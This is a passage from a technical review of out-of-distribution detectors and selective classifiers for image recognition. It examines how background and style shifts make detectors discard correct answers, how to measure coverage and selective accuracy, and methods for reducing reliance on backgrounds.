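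They also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. An untrained network has learned no classes, so the detectors should not score any image as more familiar than another, and every AUROC should be close to 50%. The AUROCs were close to 50% for the new-class photographs, but the detectors tended to flag severely blurred images as unfamiliar and to score renditions and images with heavy noise as more familiar than ordinary photographs. The detectors showed similar biases on two other types of network, except for ViM on one of them.

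This is good evidence that the scores respond to image properties unrelated to what a network has learned. It explains less about the rejections in the table, because the untrained networks scored renditions as familiar while the trained ones scored them as unfamiliar. Training must therefore have produced the unfamiliar scores or reversed the effect seen in untrained networks.

### How many correct answers the detectors discard

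A low AUROC on sketches does not prove that a detector rejects correctly classified images, because ImageNet classifiers misread many sketches and rejecting only those would be useful. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured AUROC counting an image as acceptable only if the classifier labelled it correctly, as Guérin and colleagues proposed. The AUROC of softmax probability on sketches then rose from 46.4% to 76.8%, so many of its apparent mistakes were rejections of misclassified images. The AUROC of nearest neighbours rose from 26.3% to 47.2%, still slightly below chance.

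The clearest figures come from a count of discarded images. Yang and colleagues set each threshold to refuse 75% of the new-class images and measured the share of correctly classified images that the detector refused along with them:

| Detector | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
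| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |

ViM shows the problem most clearly. On ordinary images, it discards 22.2% of the correct answers, only slightly more than softmax probability does. On corrupted images, it discards 85.3%, compared with 53.6% for softmax probability. A developer who tested both only on ordinary images would not see this larger gap.

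These thresholds are stricter than usual, refusing at least 17.8% of correctly classified ordinary images. The common 95% threshold would refuse fewer of these but accept more images of new objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that, at the 95% threshold, detectors using softmax probability accepted 66.5% of new images on average across 14 networks and three image collections.

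The same analysis explains why max-logit was 0.7 points better than softmax probability at separating ordinary images from new classes, but 2.8 points worse when the classifier's errors also counted as images to refuse. Yang and colleagues split the ordinary images by whether the classifier was right. Max-logit was slightly worse than softmax probability at separating correctly classified images from new-class images (86.3% against 86.9%), but better at separating misclassified ones (61.8% against 54.7%). Its advantage therefore came from accepting ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, which doesn't help anyone who acts on the classifier's answers.

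### OpenOOD's wider definition of acceptable

A second large comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), supports the main finding. It evaluated about 40 detection methods under the same rules. In the standard ImageNet test, a detector had to distinguish ordinary images from images of new classes. In the "full-spectrum" test, it also had to accept known classes in three shifted collections: corrupted images, renditions, and ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected using ImageNet's procedure.

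For most methods, this lowered the AUROC on near-OOD classes, the new classes that are harder to tell from known ones, by more than 10 points. The AUROC for softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which arranges the known classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues object to such refusals because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something unknown, and because a refusal deprives the user of the classifier's ability to generalise.

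That second reason depends on how well the classifier generalises, and here it generalised poorly. Its accuracy was 76.2% on the ordinary images and 54.4% on the ordinary and shifted images combined. Given the sizes of the collections, it must have classified only about 35% of the shifted images correctly. The rule from the second section justifies refusal when the chance of error is above 20%, so refusing a typical shifted image would be the better choice. The drop in AUROC therefore shows that detectors do not separate new classes from new styles, but it exaggerates how many useful answers could be lost. The count of discarded correct answers is better evidence of the harm.

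### Familiar backgrounds and new objects

None of these collections changes only the background. Corruption affects the bird as well as the forest, and a sketch alters the outline, colour and texture of everything it shows. Zooming in on the ostrich comes closer to changing only the background because it removes some of the scenery, but it also enlarges the bird and may cut part of it off. Unusual backgrounds would probably have a similar effect, because the scores do not distinguish features of the object from those of its surroundings, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

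Ming and colleagues did vary the background, although they studied the opposite error. As described in the first section, they showed landscapes without birds to classifiers trained on versions of Waterbirds. They compared these with images in which both the content and the setting were new, namely house numbers and scenes from two other collections. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary bird pictures, the detectors accepted these shares of the two kinds of image:

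| Detector | Familiar landscape, no bird | New content and setting |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Gram matrices | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The Gram-matrix detector compares the correlations between features with those seen in training. Both this detector and the Mahalanobis detector rejected almost every image with a new background, yet accepted more than half of the empty landscapes. They seem excellent on the usual kind of test image, but their results on the landscapes show that much of that performance could come from the background.

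In these versions of Waterbirds, 70% of the birds were on the matching background. Ming and colleagues varied this percentage to test whether the spurious correlation was causing detectors to accept empty landscapes. With the energy score, the share of empty landscapes accepted rose from 59.9% when half the birds matched to 74.4% when 90% did. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only four runs per setting, with a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs. The more important result for a developer is that the detector accepted most of the empty landscapes even with balanced backgrounds, so balancing the groups would not be enough to stop this error.

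They found the same pattern with faces. They trained a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair on data where most grey-haired people were men, then tested it on pictures of bald men. The energy detector accepted 71.3% of them, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of them "grey hair". The effect was much weaker on coloured digits, where the Gram-matrix detector accepted only 4.3% of the new images that shared the familiar spurious feature, so detection can work well with some combinations of data and score. An empty landscape may also be harder to reject than the boat in the earlier example, because it contains no unfamiliar object for the network to respond to.

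The experiment leaves one combination untested. For the Mahalanobis detector, the shares accepted were:

| | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Known bird | 95%, set by the threshold | not tested |
| No bird | 69.4% | 0.8% |

There is no measurement for gulls in a setting absent from the training data. If a new setting reduced the log-odds of acceptance as much for birds as it did for images without birds, the detector would accept about 6% of such gulls. This is only a guess, because house numbers and interiors differ from wild landscapes in many ways, and the presence of a bird might change the effect.

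The composite photographs made by Xiao and colleagues would allow a direct test. A researcher could select the objects that the classifier labels correctly both on a background from their own class (Mixed-Same) and on one from a random class (Mixed-Rand), then compare how often the detector rejects each version. Since both versions are edited, a higher rejection rate on Mixed-Rand would show how many more correctly classified images the detector rejects because of an unusual background. Most of those backgrounds would be familiar scenes paired with the wrong objects, so testing unfamiliar scenes would require further composites with kinds of scene absent from the training data.

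### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that these failures share a cause that no adjustment to the scores can remove. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those in training, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier's choice among known labels is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution, and in their view, training a network only to tell known classes apart does not require it to learn what is needed to determine that.

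They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network needed features that distinguish animals from machines to separate its three classes, but it didn't need any that distinguish cats from dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%. This is the same problem as in the boat example, but in a real network, because no threshold can detect a difference that is missing from the features.

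Detectors can also reject valid inputs because their features include irrelevant details, such as the background. Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance in four networks trained on ImageNet, using only the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting a particular collection of new images. This raised the average AUROC by more than 10 points. However, they needed the new images in advance to choose those directions, and in one network the best directions for detecting new ImageNet classes made the detector worse on textures and on plants and animals. The developer in the earlier example knew that shape mattered and background did not, but a distance formula applied to a real network does not include that information.

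Confidence scores can fail on ordinary pictures too. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, which lowers the classifier's confidence in any one of them. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these photographs alone from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 60%. This is close to a background effect, since the second object is often part of the scene behind the first. Conversely, networks often gave high confidence scores to close-ups of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, and detection of these was close to chance.

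Several proposed remedies also have weaknesses. Averaging over many plausible versions of a network, as an ensemble does, captures uncertainty about the network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though boats remain just as foreign to a bird classifier. An extra class for "anything else" worked in experiments when the new objects resembled the examples supplied for it, and otherwise did poorly. Generative models estimate how probable an image is, so they can make valid inputs look suspicious because they are rare. If a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly across 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model of breeds could make every dog look suspicious.

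Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues estimated the best achievable result by training a linear classifier to separate known from new images with examples of both. Even on the features of the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from the web, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. A non-linear classifier on the same features might do better, so their description of this error as irreducible is too strong, but existing detectors scored lower than even the linear one. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 features beat those of an ordinary ImageNet network of the same size in both the standard and the full-spectrum test, so the choice of network is worth a developer's attention.

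The argument is convincing about new classes but less so for a developer who wants to avoid wrong answers. When an image belongs to a known class, the decision to refuse should depend on uncertainty about the label, and Yang and colleagues found that softmax probability was the best of the nine scores in every test of that kind. An imperfect measure can also be useful. In the OpenOOD comparison, the best score on ImageNet reached an AUROC of 95.7% on far-OOD images, the easier group of new inputs. That may be enough for a hospital that mainly wants to keep photographs of furniture away from its X-ray classifier, provided the detector doesn't also refuse X-rays from a new machine.

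### When training for detection harms generalisation

Outlier exposure tries to supply the missing information during training. The developer collects images of other things and trains the network to be unsure about them. With K known classes, training minimises

average loss on labelled images + α × average loss on outliers,

where the loss on an outlier is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K. The constant α controls how much the outliers matter.

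Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with and without outliers from 597 other classes, running each setup three times. Training with outliers, known as outlier exposure, improved the detection of new classes on most test collections, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But it lowered accuracy on known classes by over 10% under covariate shift. Li and colleagues tested this with corrupted pictures and with pictures of the same objects from two other collections. Unlike the refusals described above, this loss is in the classifier itself, so removing the detector would not recover the lost accuracy.

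One possible explanation is that known and unknown objects share many features, such as fur, wheels or grass. Training the network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers with these features may weaken the features as evidence for the known classes. The remaining evidence is enough to classify a clear picture but may not be enough for a blurred or unfamiliar one.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is less certain. Li and colleagues report a significant loss there too, but Zhang and colleagues, using the same type of network, the same ten classes and the same outliers, measured an accuracy of 94.6% with outlier exposure and 95.1% without it. The experiment under covariate shift covers only one small network and one dataset, so the loss it found could be much smaller for a large pretrained model. But if both studies' figures are right, a developer who checked accuracy only on ordinary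 images would see a drop of about half a point and could release a classifier that had become much worse in new domains.

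## Measuring the classifier and the detector together

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on all valid inputs and a detector by its AUROC. A hospital can't work out from these two figures how many patients will get a correct answer from the combined system, or which patients will get no answer.

### Three figures for each group

Suppose a group contains n valid inputs, the system answers a of them, and c of those answers are correct. Three figures describe the result:

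- coverage, a/n
- selective accuracy, c/a
- the share answered correctly, c/n, which is the product of the other two

Refused inputs drop out of selective accuracy but still count in the other two figures.

Suppose a classifier and a detector receive 1,000 valid inputs, of which 100 have unusual backgrounds. The classifier is right on 95% of the usual inputs and 80% of the unusual ones. The detector accepts 95% of the usual inputs and 40% of the unusual ones. For now, we assume its decisions are independent of whether the classifier is right.

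| | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct without the detector | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| Answered with the detector | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Correct with the detector | 812 | 32 | 844 |
| Coverage | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 80% | 94.3% |
| Share answered correctly | 90% | 32% | 84% |

The detector raises accuracy from 93.5% to 94.3%, but only because unusual inputs, where the classifier is weaker, now make up 4.5% of the answers instead of 10%. The system is no more accurate on either kind of background than before. The detector prevents 14 errors and discards 91 correct answers. Unusual inputs are a tenth of the total but account for 60 of the 105 refusals, and correct answers on them fall from 80 to 32.

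The detector also reduces how much users benefit from better training. Suppose robust training raises the classifier's accuracy on unusual inputs from 60% to 80%. Without the detector, users would get 20 more correct answers per 100 unusual inputs. With the detector, which accepts only 40 of those 100, they get 8 more (32 instead of 24). A developer who reported only selective accuracy on unusual inputs would still see the full 20-point gain.

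### When refusals remove mostly errors

Real detectors may refuse wrong answers more readily than correct ones, which can change the verdict. Of the 100 unusual inputs, the classifier gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows what different detectors could do with them:

| Detector | Correct answers refused | Errors refused | Correct answers left | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 refusals, independent of correctness | 48 | 12 | 32 | 80% |
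| 60 refusals, errors first | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100% |
| 60 refusals, correct answers first | 60 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 24 refusals, well aimed | 8 | 16 | 72 | 94.7% |

The classifier gets only 20 of these inputs wrong, so a detector that refuses 60 of them must discard at least 40 correct answers, however well it ranks the inputs. The detector in the last row helps much more while refusing fewer inputs.

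In general, let e be the classifier's error rate in a group. Refusals there remove more errors than correct answers when

(share of errors refused) × e > (share of correct answers refused) × (1 − e).

When e is 20%, the detector has to refuse wrong answers at more than four times the rate of correct ones for most of its refusals to be errors. Even random refusals remove mostly errors once e is above 50%, as in the OpenOOD comparison, where the classifier was right on only about 35% of the shifted images. The case against refusing unusual backgrounds is therefore strongest for a classifier that already generalises well.

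### New classes and the cost of a refusal

Developers usually add a detector to catch inputs from new classes, but the example so far has included none. Whether the detector saves time overall depends on how many of these inputs arrive and how long errors and refusals take to handle. We again assume that it takes 10 minutes to find and correct an error and 2 minutes to label a refused photograph by hand.

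On the 1,000 valid inputs, the detector adds 67.5 minutes of work. All of this comes from the usual inputs, where 45 refusals take 90 minutes and prevent about two errors. On the unusual inputs, 60 refusals take 120 minutes and prevent 12 errors that would also have taken 120 minutes. These times are equal because the error rate on the unusual inputs is exactly 20%, the threshold that Chow's rule gives for these handling times.

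If the detector also receives new-class inputs and refuses 80% of them, each of those refusals saves 8 minutes, because any answer to such an input would be wrong. The detector then breaks even at 67.5/(0.8 × 8), or about 11 new-class inputs for every 1,000 valid ones. The table gives the break-even points for other amounts of time spent on each refusal, and for a second detector that also refuses 80% of new-class inputs but accepts 95% of valid inputs on any background.

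| Time per refusal | New-class inputs needed, detector accepts 40% of unusual inputs | New-class inputs needed, detector accepts 95% of unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 11 | 11 |
| 4 minutes | 58 | 35 |

Refusing most of the unusual inputs is the better policy for this classifier when the penalty for a refusal is low, and clearly worse when it is high. In the middle row, the two detectors have the same total penalty, although one refuses 60 of the 100 unusual inputs and the other refuses 5. The requirement therefore still needs its separate minimum coverage for each group.

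The best choice of detector also depends on the mix of inputs. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found that the relative performance of detection scores varied with the proportion of new-class inputs, their source, and how much worse it is to accept one than to misclassify a valid input. They note that a developer can choose how to weight the two errors but will know little about the proportion. Reporting the break-even point is more honest than reporting a single score that assumes, say, equal numbers of valid and new-class inputs.

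Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible refusal rule for the combined problem. In slightly simplified notation, the system should refuse input x when

w_error × e(x) + w_new × P_new(x)/P_known(x) > w_refuse.

Here e(x) is the classifier's probability of error on x, P_new(x) is how common x is among new-class inputs, and P_known(x) is how common it is among inputs like the training data. The weights reflect how serious each kind of mistake is and how often each kind of input occurs. Setting w_new to zero gives Chow's rule.

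The ratio in this rule can make the system refuse valid inputs with unusual backgrounds. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for an error, 0.3 for accepting a new class and 0.1 for a refusal, and the classifier labels a gull with a 2% chance of error. If the ratio is 0.1, the left side is 0.042 and the system answers. If the gull stands in a bamboo forest and such scenes are ten times rarer in the training data, the ratio rises to 1, the left side becomes 0.312, and the system refuses, even though the chance of error is still 2%. The rule is optimal only when valid inputs in use resemble the training data, an assumption that domain generalisation does not make.

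*SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm that sees only data from the known classes is guaranteed to approach the best rule. The 80% in the example therefore has to be measured on inputs from new classes, and it holds only for inputs like those tested.

### The risk-coverage curve

All these figures describe one threshold. To compare detectors at every threshold, researchers sort the inputs in the order the detector would accept them. They then plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the accepted inputs, called selective risk, against coverage.

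Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, gives an example that also compares the two main kinds of score from the previous section. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 images, of which it misclassified 708. One detector used softmax probability. Another used the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The table gives points on the two curves:

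| Coverage | Selective risk, softmax probability | Selective risk, feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16% | 0.96% |
| 70% | 0.61% | 2.24% |
| 80% | 1.23% | 3.36% |
| 90% | 3.14% | 5.12% |
| 100% | 7.08% | 7.08% |

Softmax probability ranked a random error as less trustworthy than a random correct answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for distance. Adding distance to a combination of softmax probability and entropy, another confidence score, lowered that figure from 92.4% to 88.1%. It also raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted images from 8 to 34. Gogulapati suggests that noise in the distances reorders images whose confidence scores are nearly equal, but did not test this.

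The result agrees with the earlier finding that distance-based detectors discard more correct answers, but it is narrower than the paper's title implies, because the study included no shifted images or new classes. The study also used only one dataset, one training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score might do better.

Gogulapati also tested how much coverage each score allows with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The method calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted images for each candidate threshold. It then keeps the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose limit is below a target. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 5%, softmax probability allowed 84.8% coverage on the test images and distance allowed 62.0%. With 250 labelled images, softmax probability allowed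 70.8%, but no threshold on distance met the target.

This guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it would not hold at a new hospital. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies guarantees under covariate shift, using unlabelled inputs from the new domain. These guarantees require a limit on how much more common any kind of input can become in that domain, so they do not cover backgrounds that never occur in the labelled data. The paper also treats the risk of a system that refuses every input as infinite, so that a system cannot be certified for avoiding errors by never answering.

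### How far a detector falls short of the best ordering

A perfect detector would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. For a classifier with accuracy A, its selective accuracy at coverage v would be 100% as long as v is no larger than A, and A/v beyond that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this limit the selective-classification gap:

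gap(v) = best possible selective accuracy at v − actual selective accuracy at v.

In the 1,000-input example, accuracy without refusals is 93.5%, which means 65 errors. Coverage is 89.5%, so the detector refuses 105 inputs. A perfect detector would include all 65 errors in those refusals and raise accuracy on the accepted inputs to 100%. The actual accuracy on those inputs is 94.3%, a gap of 5.7 points. Refusing 105 inputs at random would leave a gap of 6.5 points, so the detector achieves only about an eighth of the possible improvement.

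Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to labels that the input does not determine, a classifier too simple for the task, poor ordering, small samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift. Their analysis implies that recalibrating a detector's confidence leaves the gap unchanged if the inputs stay in the same order, because the system then accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, made the confidence values more realistic but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most. Recalibration still matters for developers who apply Chow's rule, because that rule compares the probability of error with a fixed number.

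They also tested under covariate shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and Camelyon17 tissue slides from a new hospital. The gap grew with the severity of the shift. They conclude that the inputs the system accepts are no longer the easy ones, and that it becomes confidently wrong.

Part of that growth could come from lower accuracy alone. At 80% coverage, random refusals leave a gap of 6.5 points if the classifier is right on 93.5% of inputs, but 20 points if it is right on 80%, even though the ordering is equally useless in both cases. To show that the ordering itself has worsened at a new hospital, a developer could compare the score's AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers there with its AUROC at the old hospitals. Whether the cause is lower accuracy or a worse ordering, a risk-coverage curve from the old hospitals is a poor forecast of performance at the new one.

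### Refusals that widen the gap between groups

A curve for all inputs can improve while one group does worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets with known spurious features and refused the inputs with the lowest softmax confidence. Average accuracy rose with more refusals on every dataset. The group that had been worst without refusals fared differently:

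- On CelebA, where the classifier has to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, its accuracy fell as refusals increased.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when coverage fell to 50%. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

The consequences are clearest in the X-ray case, where the task was to detect fluid around the lung. As in the earlier example of collapsed lungs, a classifier can rely on the chest tube that doctors often use to treat the condition. The worst-performing group was patients with fluid but no tube or other device, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

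Refusals can lower accuracy on a group if the classifier's errors there are more confident than its correct answers. Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 refuses every input with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose a group's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their average is 1, the classifier is right on 84% of the group, and the threshold raises this to 96% of the inputs it still answers. If their average is −0.5, it is right on 31%, and the same threshold lowers this to 18%. For normal distributions and many other symmetric ones, refusals raise accuracy on a group that starts above 50% and lower it on one that starts below.

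Even when refusals help every group, they may help the worst one least. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each system with a reference that gives the same numbers of correct and wrong answers but selects them without regard to group. In the 1,000-input example, the reference keeps 90% of the correct answers and 78% of the errors in each group. On unusual inputs, its selective accuracy would be 82% and its coverage 88%. The detector is slightly worse on selective accuracy, at 80%, and far worse on coverage, at 40%.

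They also prove that a confidence-based system can match the reference on the worst group only if its earliest refusals come disproportionately from that group. If the classifier errs four times as often on that group, the system must also refuse at least four times as large a share of it. A difference in coverage is therefore not always a fault, because accuracy can require it.

Their remedy was to train with Group DRO, which makes the groups' accuracies more similar before the model refuses any inputs. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as the model refused more inputs, at a rate close to the reference. Later researchers still consider the problem open, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that refusals can amplify disparities where a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

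### Unequal coverage in pretrained models

Jones and colleagues concentrated on selective accuracy and left the fairness of unequal coverage to others. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured unequal coverage in three vision-language models without further training: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP, a related model. They set one threshold per model on the Waterbirds validation images, aiming for 80% coverage, and applied it to every group in the test set. They used two scores: the difference between the two class logits, which ranks images exactly as softmax probability does on this two-class task, and the larger logit alone (max-logit).

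| Model and score | Coverage, all images | Coverage, least-answered group | Selective risk, all images | Selective risk, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, logit difference | 80.3% | 67.0% | 9.8% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, max-logit | 79.9% | 75.7% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| LAION CLIP, logit difference | 81.9% | 59.9% | 7.3% | 25.7% |
| LAION CLIP, max-logit | 79.7% | 75.7% | 9.2% | 25.4% |
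| SigLIP, logit difference | 80.5% | 64.9% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| SigLIP, max-logit | 81.3% | 75.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% |

A detector based on the logit difference is more likely to reject unusual combinations of bird and background, even when the model labels them correctly. Among correctly classified images, those with matching backgrounds ranked above those with mismatched backgrounds in 67% to 72% of random pairs. Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same birds onto new scenes. Switching between land and water changed the logit difference 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. The pictures are composites, so real photographs might give a different ratio, but this experiment gives more direct evidence about backgrounds than the tests on sketches and corrupted pictures.

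Greater accuracy did not reliably narrow the gap between a model's overall coverage and its coverage of the least-answered group. Moving to a larger OpenAI CLIP model raised accuracy from 84.5% to 95.0% but widened the gap from 13.3 to 31.8 percentage points. Moving to a larger LAION model narrowed it from 22.0 to 9.1 points.

Max-logit gave more even coverage on Waterbirds but made more errors overall. It was a poor choice on NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. There it changed the coverage difference by between +0.3 and −4.3 points and raised the worst context's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

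Entirely random refusals would give every group the same coverage, so more even coverage is not an achievement by itself. Sahoo and colleagues therefore added random noise to the logit difference and measured the effect on coverage and errors. For OpenAI CLIP on NICO++, a noisy version did at least as well as max-logit on both measures, and better on at least one. A developer who claims to have made refusals fairer should have to show that their method beats this baseline.

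### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs results from domains that supplied no training data, with the classifier and threshold fixed beforehand. Small groups need particular care because refusals make them even smaller. Sahoo and colleagues report no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered images. Twenty-five answered images is a sensible minimum for reporting a rate, but far too few to show that a system meets a strict requirement.

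| Item to report | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without refusals, for each group and domain | Separates the classifier's errors from the detector's refusals |
| Coverage for each group and domain | Shows who gets no answer |
| Selective accuracy for each group, with the number of answers and an interval | Shows how far users can trust the answers |
| Share of valid inputs answered correctly, for each group | Prevents high selective accuracy from hiding low coverage |
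| Numbers of correct and wrong answers among the refusals | Shows whether the detector removes mostly errors |
| Risk-coverage curve for each domain, beside the best possible curve and random refusals | Shows whether another threshold would help, and how well the score orders inputs |
| Threshold, the data used to set it, and the coverage intended and achieved | Shows whether the threshold carries over to new domains |
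| Results for softmax probability at the same coverage | Shows whether a more complex detector is worth having |
| Share of new-class inputs refused, for each type, including new objects on familiar backgrounds | Tests the purpose of the detector, including cases where the background could mislead it |
| Costs of an error and a refusal, and the number of new-class inputs at which the detector breaks even | Lets each site decide whether it needs the detector |

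## Building a detector that tolerates unusual backgrounds

An image's background can make a detector reject a valid input, like the gull in the bamboo forest, or accept a new object, like the boat on a familiar lake. Researchers have proposed many detectors that should depend less on the background, but have mostly tested them on cases like the boat. A detector that rejects the boat may still reject the gull, so developers have to check which error a published result measures.

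### Removing the background from the features

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) change the classifier but not the detection score. They use NURD (Nuisance-Randomized Distillation), an algorithm originally designed to protect classifiers from spurious correlations. The developer must know the spurious feature in advance.

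For confidence scores, they only reweight the training images. An image of class y on background z gets the weight

p(y)/p(y given z).

To stop the background from predicting the class in the training data, each image can be weighted by the proportion of images in its class times the proportion with its background, divided by the proportion with both. In the original Waterbirds training set, this weight is 14.7 for a waterbird on land and 0.78 for a landbird on land.

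For distance scores, the method adds a penalty on the mutual information between the background and the pair (features, class). Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. A second network estimates it by predicting the background. This network must be retrained after every step of the main network, so training takes a lot of computation.

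The penalty has to include the class, as an example from the paper's appendix shows. Let y describe the object and z the background, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the network's only feature be the fractional part of y + z. This feature is independent of z. For new objects with y between −1 and 0, suppose the feature is y + z. Half of them then get a value between 0 and 1, the same range as known objects. But the feature and y together determine z, so a penalty that includes the class would rule out this feature.

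On a version of Waterbirds where 70% of the birds had matching backgrounds, reweighting raised the energy detector's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%. The detector had to reject landscapes without birds. The results varied a great deal with the random seed used to generate the dataset, though the direction of the effect did not. Using the outer border of each image in place of a background label worked about as well.

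The penalty lowered the classifier's balanced accuracy on this dataset from 93.1% to 88.8%. The features still predicted the background with an AUROC of 74%, down from 92%. The penalty also made softmax probability a worse detector, so a developer should use the penalty only with a distance score.

Zhang and Ranganath did not report separately how often the detector refused birds on mismatched backgrounds, but half the test birds were on such backgrounds. Because AUROC on a mixed set is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, the score of 86.9% implies at least 73.7% for the mismatched birds. This is some evidence that the detector tolerates unusual pairings, but not that it tolerates backgrounds absent from training, because the method only makes the features independent of the backgrounds in the training data.

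### Subtracting style from the score

SEM, the score that Yang and colleagues proposed along with full-spectrum detection, does not need labels for the background. It is

SEM = log [p(x)/p(x_n)] = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

Here x stands for the features in the network's last layers, which reflect both content and style. The style features x_n are the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. SEM uses a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to estimate how common each set of features is. The detector rejects an image when SEM is low.

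The formula assumes that style and content are independent, so p(x) = p(content) × p(x_n), and dividing by p(x_n) leaves only p(content). Suppose a gull's shape has a log-probability of −5, and its surroundings have a log-probability of −2 at sea and −12 in a forest. Then log p(x) falls from −7 at sea to −17 in the forest, but SEM is −5 in both places.

A spurious correlation breaks this assumption. If style identifies the background and depends on the class, the formula gives

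SEM = log p(content) + log [p/p].

In the Waterbirds training set, the second term is +1.3 for a waterbird on water and −2.7 for a waterbird on land. SEM therefore still penalises the unusual background by 4.0, although this is where a developer most needs it to be neutral.

SEM did well when the new images resembled the training images in style. In the chest X-ray benchmark, its AUROC against bone X-rays and CT scans was 97.2%, compared with 80.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 21.7% for softmax probability. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of valid X-rays, it accepted 85.6% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that dividing by a very small p(x_n) raises the score of an image with a very strange style. A hospital would need another check to reject such photographs.

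The subtraction also explains less of the improvement than one might expect from the formula. In a benchmark of handwritten digits, using SEM instead of log p(x) alone raised the score from 87.3% to 88.5% on the harder new classes and from 60.8% to 69.7% on the easier ones. Much of the remaining improvement came from fine-tuning the network with artificially blended images.

The digit benchmark measures tolerance of shifted images, although it pools them with ordinary ones. Of its 45,330 valid images, 35,330 are shifted images from other sources, such as photographs of house numbers. A detector that accepts 95% of all valid images must therefore accept at least 93.6% of the shifted ones. At the 95% threshold, SEM accepted only 10.9% of the images of letters in notMNIST, which look much like the training digits. The benchmark does not check whether the classifier read the accepted digits correctly,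 and a network trained on clean handwriting may misread many house numbers.

### Training on more varied images

Data augmentation changes the training images in ways that preserve their labels. AugMix, for example, applies several random chains of simple operations, such as rotation and contrast changes, and blends the results with the original. In the OpenOOD comparison, Zhang and colleagues combined AugMix with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. On the full-spectrum ImageNet test, this raised the AUROC on near-OOD classes from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result in that test.

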